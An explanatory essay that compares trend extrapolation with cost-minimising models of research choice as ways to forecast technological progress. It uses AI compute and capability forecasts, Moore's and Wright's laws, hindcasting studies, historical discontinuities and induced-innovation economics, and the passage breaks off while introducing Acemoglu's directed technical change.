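# Cost-minimising research choices and trend extrapolation as models of technological progress

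## What the two models say

Technological forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, and when. One common method is to track how fast some measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip, has improved and assume that it will keep improving at that rate. Economists often start instead from the idea that technologies improve because people work on them, and that those people have budgets, deadlines and alternatives. When one way of building something becomes too expensive or too slow, they look for another.

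Each model has to account for the direction of progress (which technical approach engineers end up using) and its timing (when a given level of performance arrives). The two models' dates can differ by years. In AI, the disagreement became public in 2021, over a forecast that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had written the year before for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI and projected how much developers could afford. Her median date was around 2050, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected that researchers are "economic agents", unlike a chunk of ice tumbling through space in its "unchanging direction of previous motion". He argued that they would look for quicker and cheaper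 ways to reach the next goal, and that if human-level AI came as late as 2040, it would come by a method that nobody in 2020 knew.

### Terms

A milestone is a fixed level of performance, such as beating the world chess champion, whose date or cost of arrival someone wants to explain or forecast. The description has to include the conditions. Brundage (2015) pointed out in *Modeling Progress in AI* that a vision algorithm performs differently on an ordinary consumer computer than on the world's largest cluster, so at any time there are several "states of the art" and a forecaster has to pick one. A route is one technical way of reaching a milestone, with its own cost and rate of improvement. Airships and aeroplanes were two routes to carrying passengers across the Atlantic.

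Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured series at its past rate, without modelling the choices behind it. It needs very little: a series, a rate, and the assumption that whatever produced the rate will carry on. A cost-minimising model needs much more. The modeller supplies a list of routes, the cost of each, the speed at which each cost falls, and what the researchers are after. From these the modeller works out which route they will take to reach the milestone at least cost, or soonest for a given budget. Direction is then a result of the calculation, whereas someone who extends a trend has already settled the direction by choosing which series to extend. (Economists have a related hypothesis about inputs, induced innovation: a rise in an input's price directs invention towards using less of that input.)

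Most of the current argument is about AI, which has its own terms. Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large amount of data, mostly text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Post-training then trains the model further, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants.

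Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run. R&D compute is larger because it includes all the computation a developer uses for research, including failed experiments. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is slightly misleading because it also covers better data, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. For example, if a developer uses four times as many operations, and its methods need half as many to reach the same performance, its effective compute is eight times as large.

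The time horizon is a measure of output. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate (or another stated rate, such as 80%). The evaluation group METR maintains the best-known series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mainly for software tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's figures as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though the interval around the last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, so "a time horizon of one day" is a meaningful milestone only if the type of task is specified.

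### Two routes to one milestone

Suppose a laboratory has $10 million to spend on reaching a milestone, and there are two routes to it. Route A would cost $1 billion today, and its cost halves every two years. Route B would cost $10 billion today, but its cost halves every year. When will the laboratory reach the milestone?

In millions of dollars, with t in years, the costs are

A(t) = 1,000 × 2^(−t/2)

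B(t) = 10,000 × 2^(−t)

The costs of both routes follow the Moore's law form, falling by a constant percentage each year (about 29% for A and 50% for B). Under the main alternative, Wright's law, cost would fall by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Route A has to become 100 times cheaper to fit the budget, which takes 2 × log₂(100), or about 13.3 years. Route B has to become 1,000 times cheaper, but this takes only log₂(1,000), or about 10 years. Both routes cost $100 million when 2^(t/2) = 10, at about year 6.6.

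| Year | Route A | Route B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000m | $10,000m | A |
| 4 | $250m | $625m | A |
| 6.6 | $100m | $100m | equal |
| 8 | $63m | $39m | B |
| 10 | $31m | $10m | B |
| 13.3 | $10m | $1m | B |

A forecaster who plots only route A gets an excellent fit. Every prediction about A comes true, including the prediction that A will cost $10 million in year 13.3. But the forecast of the milestone is more than three years late, because the laboratory reaches it by route B, and nothing in the data on A indicated that it would.

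A second forecaster plots the lowest cost available by any route. Until year 6.6, this line is the same as the first forecaster's. Then its halving time drops from two years to one. By year 8, the second forecaster can see that $39 million is two halvings away from $10 million and can correct the predicted date to year 10. But in year 5, this forecaster would also have predicted year 13.3. Plotting the lowest cost reveals the switch only after it has happened. Predicting the switch requires knowing B's cost and how fast it is falling while B is still the worse option, which is impossible if no one has thought of B yet.

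Without that knowledge, we can conclude only that the milestone will arrive by year 13.3 if A's trend holds, because adding a route to the list can bring the date forward but never push it back. This is the core of Yudkowsky's argument: knowledge accumulates, so the cheapest current way of doing something tends to give way to a cheaper one, even when nobody can say which. The argument is sound if A's trend doesn't stall, but it can't be used to estimate how early the milestone will arrive. It might be three weeks early or three years early.

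The fixed budget also matters, because fast-growing spending favours whichever route is ahead now. Suppose the laboratory starts with $10 million and doubles its budget every year. It can then afford route A after about 4.4 years, at $215 million, and route B only after 5 years. The milestone arrives before the curves cross, so researchers take route A. The forecaster who had extended the trends in A's cost and the budget would have been right, even though everyone minimises costs.

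### Which trend?

Forecasters apply the word "extrapolation" to very different series. In its review of earlier work, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) lists extrapolations of the compute behind landmark AI models, investment in large projects, the efficiency of algorithms, and the ratings of chess programs. In the example above, a forecaster could extend A's cost (a route trend), the laboratory's budget (an input trend), or the lowest cost of reaching the milestone by any route, which tracks the outcome. In AI, forecasters more often track the outcome with a capability trend, which is the performance of the best available model, however its developers built it.

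*From AGI to ASI* (2026) contains a typical input forecast. Compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, and multiplying together the gains from better hardware, more investment and better algorithms gives growth in effective compute of about tenfold a year. That is still a statement about inputs. A forecaster needs a further step to get from compute to ability, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the step explicit. In simplified form it is

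Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is now the multiplier from algorithmic progress (not route A) and F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. A change of route can enter this equation in two places. It raises A if the new method does the old job with fewer operations. It alters F if the same effective compute now buys longer tasks than before. Someone who extends C alone will miss both.

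Pretraining illustrates the problem with tracking only one route. Pretraining and post-training are stages of one process, so they are not rivals in quite the way that A and B are. But a developer can often raise a model's performance by spending more on either, so a mix that favours one is a different route from a mix that favours the other. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute and was a reasonable proxy for capability, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers then began to put more into post-training. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), reports figures from Kaplan for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.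 GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. An observer who saw only the loss curve would have seen almost no progress from GPT-4o to o3 and would have ranked GPT-4.5 first.

A capability trend does show such a change, as a bend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to put many tests on a single scale without assuming anything about how ability grows with time or training compute, so the scale can be used however the progress came about. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on its own capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which developers train them to do mainly in post-training.) Like the second forecaster in the example, anyone who tracked this index would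 have had the old slope until the switch and the new one some months later.

Much of the dispute over Cotra's forecast depends on which data series is used to estimate algorithmic progress. In Yudkowsky's essay, which is written as a dialogue, an imagined speaker for Open Philanthropy gives the natural reply that the forecast already allows for more efficient methods, because it includes algorithmic progress that halves the compute required every two to three years. Whether that reply works depends on the series. A rate based on the least compute needed to reach a fixed result by any method includes past switches between methods, and extending it assumes that such switches will remain about as frequent and as large. A rate based on refinements to one method leaves them out. Yudkowsky objected that the reply implies researchers could match any AI result of 2021 with the techniques of 2006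 and about fifty times the compute, which he plainly did not believe. His objection has some force, because the compute needed by two methods can be compared only if the older one could have reached the milestone at all.

### Cheapest and earliest

In the same essay Yudkowsky remarks that people buy where goods are "cheapest and delivered earliest". With a fixed budget these aims coincide in the example, since the first route to fall to $10 million is also the cheapest on that day. Without one, they can lead to different choices. A laboratory with $1 billion and a rival close behind would take route A today. A patient one would wait ten years and pay a hundredth as much for route B, or wait thirteen years and pay a thousandth. A laboratory that cared only about cost would never buy, because the price is always lower next year. A cost-minimising model therefore needs a deadline, a budget or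 a penalty for delay before it yields a date.

Even with a fixed budget, construction time can make the cheaper route slower. If route B, the cheaper one, needed four years of building after the laboratory had paid for it, B would deliver in year 14. Route A, with no such wait, would deliver in year 13.3.

Time and cost both seem to have shaped GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before, but GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, gives two reasons. The first is time, because even the richest developer has to wait for data centres to be built. Staying on trend would have taken about 10^27 operations and at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips, by an Epoch AI analyst's estimate, when the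 company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. The second is cost, because researchers had found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance.

The two reasons imply different futures. If a shortage of chips held back large pretraining runs, they should return when the new data centres open, whereas labs that chose a cheaper route have reason to keep using it while it stays cheaper. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3. That fits the shortage explanation, but better pretraining methods also lower loss, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) attributes the steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term investment in both research and compute.

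## The case for extrapolating the trend

Outsiders can struggle to explain a developer's choice of research route even after the fact, as they did with GPT-5. A forecaster who uses a cost-minimising model has to predict such choices in advance, for every developer. People who extrapolate trends doubt that anyone can do this, because no outsider can list all the routes that researchers are considering, let alone those that nobody has thought of yet.

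Knowing a technology in detail doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?* that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the US were too low by a factor of about three.

Extrapolators also argue that a forecaster may not need to list the individual improvements. Suppose 100 separate improvements, by different people, lower a product's cost each year. Each cuts the cost by 0.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1%, so the effect of any single improvement is close to unpredictable. Together they cut the cost by about 10%. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 0.1% × √100, or 1%, so the cost will fall by between 8% and 12% in nearly every year. The argument fails if one improvement is far larger than the rest, or if something speeds them all up or slows them all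 down at once.

Whether real technologies behave like this is an empirical question. Brundage reviewed the forecasting literature and reported that quantitative forecasts generally do better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts better than long-term ones. The first finding counts against informal judgement, but not against a cost-minimising model, which is also quantitative. Better evidence comes from researchers who tested simple trends on data they had not used to fit them.

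### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore, later the chief executive of Intel, who forecast in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year and in 1975 revised this to every two years. The general form, for costs, is

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

where p is the cost of one unit, t is time in years and μ is the annual rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling. For solar modules μ is about −0.10, so their price falls by roughly 10% a year. In Farmer and Lafond's data it is −0.02 for American milk and −0.50 for transistors, which is a fall of 39% a year. Time is the only variable. If every government halved its research budget tomorrow, the forecast would stay the same.

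Wright's law replaces time with experience:

p(x) = p(1) × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units an industry has ever made. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, the cost falls by 20%. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed this relationship in 1936 after studying aircraft production. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design. Later researchers extended the law to industries whose designs kept changing.

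Early studies found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) think this figure almost certainly reflects a biased sample. Their estimates imply falls of about 5% for wind turbines, 23% for solar modules and 44% for transistors. To predict when a technology will reach a given cost, a forecaster using Wright's law also has to predict how fast production will grow.

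### Testing the formulas on old data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such formulas on 62 technologies, including industrial chemicals, computer memory and beer. They used every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data measured in the same unit throughout. They tested the formulas by hindcasting, in which they picked a past year, fitted each formula to the data up to that year, and compared its forecasts with the costs of later years. They repeated this for the other possible starting years.

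Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas. Three were Moore's law, Wright's law and a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag. In the fourth, cost depends on annual production, to capture economies of scale. The fifth combined annual and cumulative production, and the sixth, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined cumulative production with time. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

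The failure of the Nordhaus formula supports the extrapolators' preference for simple models. When a series has only 10 to 39 annual observations, each extra parameter makes a model more likely to fit noise. A model with several routes, each with its own cost and rate of improvement, has even more parameters and will have the same problem unless the modeller can measure those parameters directly.

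Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Errors were also larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a typical range of error from 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents.

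### How large the errors are

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know in advance how wrong a forecast was likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In this equation, y is the logarithm of cost, μ is its average annual change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The equation describes a random walk, in which shocks are permanent, so the forecaster starts from the latest price and expects it to fall at the usual rate. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated departures from it as temporary. When material costs pushed up solar prices in the years before 2009, their method predicted a sharp drop back to the line the next year.

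To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m annual changes, multiplies by τ and adds the result to the current value. There are two sources of error. The shocks of the next τ years will accumulate, which contributes a variance of σ²τ. And the average of m past changes is only an estimate of μ, with variance σ²/m. Multiplying that estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which contributes σ²τ²/m. The total is

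variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For example, let σ be 0.1 and suppose we use ten past changes to forecast ten years ahead. The variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2, so the standard deviation is about 0.45. This is on a logarithmic scale, so the typical error is a factor of e^0.45, or about 1.6. If μ is −0.10, a product that costs $100 today should cost about $37 in ten years, and there is roughly a two in three chance that the true cost will lie between $24 and $58. The typical error is equivalent to about four and a half years of progress. Using forty past changes instead of ten would only reduce the factor to 1.4, because past changes don't help us predict the shocks of the next ten years.

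Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only six years of data and reaching at most twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to come in runs, so the shocks don't cancel out as quickly as independent ones would. Correcting for this raises the typical error in the example above from a factor of 1.6 to about 1.8.

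Two other results bear on whether trends are stable. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used longer stretches of past data, up to the sixteen annual changes they tried in their main analysis. If rates of improvement kept changing, older data would have made the forecasts worse. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, but the difference up to eleven years ahead could easily have been chance.

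Individual years are still very noisy. The annual change in solar prices has a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so years of rising prices are not unusual. Extrapolators rely on averaging, which works much better over decades than from one year to the next.

Farmer and Lafond did not remove breaks in the trend from their data, so their forecast errors include the effects of any changes of route. This is perhaps the best answer to the example of routes A and B. In their data, faster-improving technologies are also more erratic, with σ equal to roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the annual rate of decline. A technology improving as fast as route A would have a σ of about 0.28. By the simple formula, a ten-year forecast based on ten past changes would typically be wrong by a factor of 3.6. The switch to route B made the forecast for year 10 wrong by a factor of about three, since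 the milestone cost $10 million instead of $31 million. A forecaster who knew nothing about B but put this error band around A's trend would have considered that outcome fairly ordinary.

This argument supports the error band better than the central forecast. Random shocks can delay the milestone or bring it forward, but a new route, like route B, only brings it forward. If researchers switch routes more often than they did in the years the data cover, the central forecast will be too pessimistic.

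When both routes have a record, extrapolation can directly estimate when the switch will happen. Farmer and Lafond calculated the chance that solar modules would undercut a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and had no tendency to get cheaper. The chance reached 50% in 2024, about eleven years later. This is the same crossing-point calculation as for A and B, with uncertainty added.

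Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 technologies. Their forecasts used the amount each industry went on to produce, which a real forecaster would not know. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two formulas usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, because production tends to grow at a steady rate.

Newer work has applied the formulas to other fields, with mixed success. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit follows Wright's law closely, but that the decline per doubling became steeper around 2010. Extending the earlier curve would therefore have overestimated later launch costs. If the amount launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the newer curve implies a fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040. This projection can't yet count as a successful forecast.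 *Technological knowledge progress* applies the same family of laws to the technological knowledge of 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017. The laws give conflicting results there, even on whether accumulated experience speeds up or slows down progress. The good results so far are for the unit costs of particular products.

### Sudden jumps

Pooled errors could hide rare events in which a technology leaps far ahead of its trend. The research group AI Impacts searched for such events to learn whether AI might progress abruptly. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions, some by offering a bounty, and deliberately favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a jump. It found enough data for 38 trends.

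AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years it was ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose that a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new invention took it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

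Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that produced large, robust jumps. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Of the 38 trends studied, 12 (32%) contained at least one such jump. These jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, but accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years' progress.

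AI Impacts regards its figures as a loose upper bound because of how it chose the trends. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without jumps in mind. He judged, mostly from reading Wikipedia articles, that 12 of the technologies (24%) had made a big jump. He guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 8%. Someone involved in the AI Impacts study replied that a third might be too low, since three of the seven big jumps that both projects had examined did meet the standard. Both projects suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare, though neither gives a precise base rate.

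The number of large jumps in a trend depended greatly on what people measured. AI Impacts (2015) separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the product's purpose. The 16 product features had two large jumps each on average, while the six measures of a product's main performance had none. Nuclear weapons, for example, released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but it isn't clear that they were a cheaper source of explosive power at first. The Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Such jumps are less of a problem for forecasting what buyers will pay for than for forecasting records.

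Several other jumps occurred when a fast-improving technology crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the best ocean liners of that decade, but only for a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could first fly that far. By then they were about four times as fast as the liners. A forecaster could have seen the jump coming by following the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not by following only Atlantic crossings. Grace makes the same point about rockets and the missile of 1957.

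The list also includes a jump that knowing the possible research routes would not have helped anyone predict. Physicists believed that a theory from 1957 ruled out superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and the next year they found another that superconducted above 90 kelvin. The second discovery was a jump of 140 years. Extrapolation missed it by a wide margin, but a cost-minimising model would have too, because experts thought the route didn't exist.

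Jumps often marked the start of a new trend. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 series, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the discovery of ceramic superconductors, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. But the tallest pyramid, built about a century after Djoser's, kept its height record for nearly four thousand years. The old rate is therefore a poor guide to progress after a jump, and forecasters have to wait for new data.

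### Survivors, ceilings and endings

All these tests may suffer from survivorship bias, because people keep long records of technologies that succeed and stop collecting data on those that fall out of use. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear decline. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They made this choice using each technology's whole record, including later years that a forecaster at the time would not have had. They could therefore have dropped a technology that improved for eight years and then got worse, which is the kind on which extrapolation fails. Removing half of the technologies at random did not change their results, but a random cut cannot reveal a bias that all the technologies share. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a "strong sample bias" in their own data, which came from published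 experience curves.

Extrapolators can reply that failed technologies matter less if the forecast is about the outcome. If airships fail and aeroplanes succeed, the time it takes to cross the Atlantic still falls. This is a good reply for someone tracking the best result from any technology, but it doesn't help someone who has committed to one. Nuclear power and solar cells both entered practical use in the late 1950s. Nuclear electricity then became two or three times as expensive, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330. In 1960, neither technology had a long enough record for a forecaster to extrapolate this difference.

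Another objection is that improvement follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again as the technology nears a physical limit. In coal power, for example, fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity, and the price of coal has shown no lasting decline in 150 years. A typical plant turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even an extraordinary improvement to two-thirds would only halve the fuel needed. An engineer can work out this limit from physics before progress slows enough for it to show in the cost data.

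Slower progress at Farmer and Lafond's longest horizons fits the S-curve, but they had few forecasts that far ahead. Over very long periods, computing has instead improved at an increasing rate, rather than the constant rate of Moore's law. The usual explanation is that engineers move to a new technology as progress in the old one slows, so that many S-curves join into one long trend. This is a fair defence of extrapolation, but it relies on the same assumption as the cost-minimising model, that researchers look for a better route when the current one stops yielding improvements.

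The last objection is that past data don't show when a trend will end. From the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, the Royal Navy's largest warships grew along a curve that, if extended, would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Nothing in the earlier measurements showed where the growth would stop. The Great Eastern appeared about a decade before that date, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

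Farmer and Lafond's method estimates the probability of bad outcomes. Using prices up to 2013, they put the chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, based on an error formula they had checked against dozens of other technologies. But the formula has no input for a silicon shortage, a new tariff or an approaching physical limit, so it would give the same 5% for any technology with the same price history, even one whose engineers knew they were running out of ideas.

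## The case that costs steer the direction of research

A silicon shortage makes solar modules more expensive. It may also change what engineers try to invent next, because a module that needs less silicon is now worth more. Economists who take this view treat research as an investment, so they expect people to do more of one line of research if its return rises.

Forecasters often leave out the effect of costs on the direction of research. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, observes that most models of climate policy, and of economic policy in general, assume that science alone determines the rate and direction of technical change, regardless of prices and taxes. An extrapolated trend likewise does not respond to changes in prices or taxes.

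### Hicks's idea and Salter's objection

The idea that costs steer research goes back to the British economist John Hicks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), he asked why so many inventions save labour. Inventions that mainly save capital were hard to find, and the standard example was wireless. Hicks argued that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", directed at using less of the more expensive input. In Europe, capital had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive. He also considered whether people noticed labour-saving inventions more because they caused more social friction, and whether the mechanical science of the previous two centuries happened to favour machinery, but he thought neither explanation was enough.

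Hicks attributed only some inventions to price changes. He called these "induced" and the rest "autonomous", and he assumed that autonomous inventions favour neither labour nor capital in the long run. He observed that a mixture of the two kinds would then save labour on balance.

Hicks also divided induced inventions into two groups. If a machine does an hour's work for $12, a wage rise from $10 to $15 an hour makes it worth using, but it wouldn't have paid before. If the higher wage instead leads engineers to search for alternatives and they find a machine that does the work for $8, that machine would have paid at the old wage too, had anyone known about it. Hicks thought inventions of this second kind were perhaps not very common, and most likely to matter in industries that had kept old methods for a long time. They matter for forecasting because they can eventually make a product cheaper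 than it was before the price of one of its inputs rose.

Hicks did not explain how a higher wage would lead a firm to choose labour-saving research. In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter objected that it wouldn't, because a firm wants to reduce its total costs and doesn't care which input it saves. Suppose a factory spends $60 on labour and $40 on capital for each unit it makes. If wages rise by half, the labour bill becomes $90, but an invention that saves $5 of labour is still worth exactly as much as one that saves $5 of capital. Salter added that competitive firms already adjust their use of inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings in the same amount, so no input is expensive compared with what it contributes.

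Salter was right about what firms want, but prices may still affect research. His objection shows only that we can't work out the effect from prices alone, because we also need to know which inventions are possible and how much each would save.

### Choosing from a menu of inventions

In 1964 the economist Charles Kennedy proposed a frontier of possible inventions. It gives the fastest rate at which researchers can reduce the labour needed per unit of output for a given rate of reduction in the capital needed, and the faster they reduce one, the more slowly they can reduce the other.

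Binswanger (1972), in *Induced Innovation*, compares two technologies that cost the same to develop, one that needs 10% less labour and one that needs 10% less capital. If labour makes up 60% of total cost and capital 40%, the first cuts total cost by 6% and the second by 4%. Every firm will choose the labour-saving technology, even though firms care only about total cost. If the two inputs had equal shares, firms would be indifferent. This answers Salter, because the same percentage saving is worth more on the input with the larger share of cost.

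With a full frontier, firms usually pursue some of each. If s is labour's share of cost, and a and b are the annual percentage reductions in labour and capital per unit, the firm maximises

annual fall in total cost = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose the frontier is a quarter-circle, a² + b² = 25. The best mix then has a/b = s/(1 − s). When labour's share is 60%, the firm reduces labour by about 4.2% a year and capital by 2.8%. If wages rise by half and the firm can't quickly replace workers with machines, labour's share rises to $90 out of $130, or 69%. The best mix then shifts towards saving labour, to 4.6% and 2.0%, even though the science hasn't changed.

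Kennedy's theory also offered an explanation for why labour's share of national income had stayed roughly constant for decades while capital per worker grew. The explanation depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is below 1, firms can't easily replace one input with the other, so labour's share rises as labour becomes scarcer relative to capital. Firms then put more research into saving labour, which brings the share down again. If the elasticity is above 1, the same research raises labour's share further, and the share doesn't stabilise.

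Two years after Kennedy, the economist Syed Ahmad gave a different version, in which firms choose between whole designs. A firm's fixed research budget is enough to develop one of several designs. The firm has a wide choice of proportions of labour and capital before it starts, but can't change them very much once it has developed a design. For example, suppose three designs would cost the same to develop, and an hour of machine time costs $10.

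| Design | Labour hours | Machine hours | Unit cost at a $10 wage | Unit cost at a $20 wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | $120 | $220 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | $110 | $170 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | $130 | $160 |

The firm develops design 2 when the wage is $10 and design 3 when it is $20. Each design is a route in the sense used here, so a change in one price has moved the firm to a different route.

Salter would have called this ordinary substitution, because he counted every design that existing science allows as already available to the firm. Part of the dispute is therefore about terminology, which makes little difference to a forecaster. Under either label, the firm has to pay for research before it can use the design, and someone who knows the wage and the three designs can predict which one it will pay to develop.

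Research takes years, so the relevant prices are those the firm expects when the work is finished. Suppose labour and capital each cost $50 per unit of output today, but wages are rising by 3% a year and the price of capital is flat. If the firm keeps using them in the same proportions, its labour bill will reach about $90 in twenty years. A 10% saving in labour will then be worth $9, against $5 for the same saving in capital. The firm could therefore have good reason to start labour-saving research while the two bills are still equal.

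The direction of research depends on its cost as well as its benefits. In *Optimal "Induced" Technical Change*, Kamien and Schwartz (1968) argue that the best direction for a firm with a fixed research budget depends on its initial technology, relative input prices and the relative cost of obtaining each kind of improvement. A firm that spends more on labour than on capital will still work on saving capital if saving labour is much harder. Binswanger compares this to growing bananas in Quebec, which is possible in heated greenhouses but which nobody does commercially because it is far too expensive.

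### Where does the menu come from?

William Nordhaus criticised these theories in 1973 for not explaining the frontier. Kennedy assumed that firms faced the same trade-off every year, whatever they had already invented, so saving another 4% of labour would be no harder after a century of saving labour than at the start. Kennedy also didn't explain in any detail what determines how far out the frontier lies, and therefore how fast technology improves overall.

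Forecasts from this theory depend on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the frontier is lopsided, so that the same research spending buys either a 3% cut in labour or a 10% cut in capital. If labour is 60% of total cost and capital is 40%, the first option lowers total cost by 1.8% and the second by 4%, so firms will save capital even though they spend more on labour. A modeller who can choose the frontier's shape after seeing what firms invented can explain any outcome. The theory can forecast the direction of research only if the modeller has measured the frontier beforehand or has good reason to think it stayed the same while prices changed.

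If the frontier is very lopsided, prices hardly affect the direction of research. In the extreme case, nature fixes what researchers will find, whatever they are looking for. Binswanger compares this to Columbus setting out for India and finding America because it was there. He thought that nature is usually more flexible, and that a given research budget could produce many different processes. He proposed treating research as an investment whose pace and direction depend on the state of basic science, the cost of development, the size of the market, input prices, the interest rate and conditions such as patent protection. How much each factor matters is then an empirical question.

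The economist Jacob Schmookler studied US patents and hundreds of important inventions in four industries. In most cases, the necessary scientific knowledge had been available for decades before anyone made the invention. This suggests that science often allows an invention long before there is enough reason to make it. But his sample includes only inventions that people eventually made, so it leaves out any that people wanted but science did not allow.

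### Scarce inputs and large markets

Another weakness of Kennedy's theory is that its firms maximise the current rate at which costs fall and ignore later profits. Acemoglu (2001) explains in *Factor Prices and Technical Change* why economists in the 1960s settled for this. If a firm can improve its technology as well as hire more labour and capital, doubling all three more than doubles its output. The usual theory of perfect competition can't handle that, and economists had not yet developed a theory that could.

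From 1998 onwards, Daron Acemoglu rebuilt the theory around profit-seeking inventors and called the result directed technical change. In one version, skilled and unskilled workers use different kinds of machines to make different kinds of goods. Inventors have a monopoly on each machine they invent, and they choose which group of workers to invent for.

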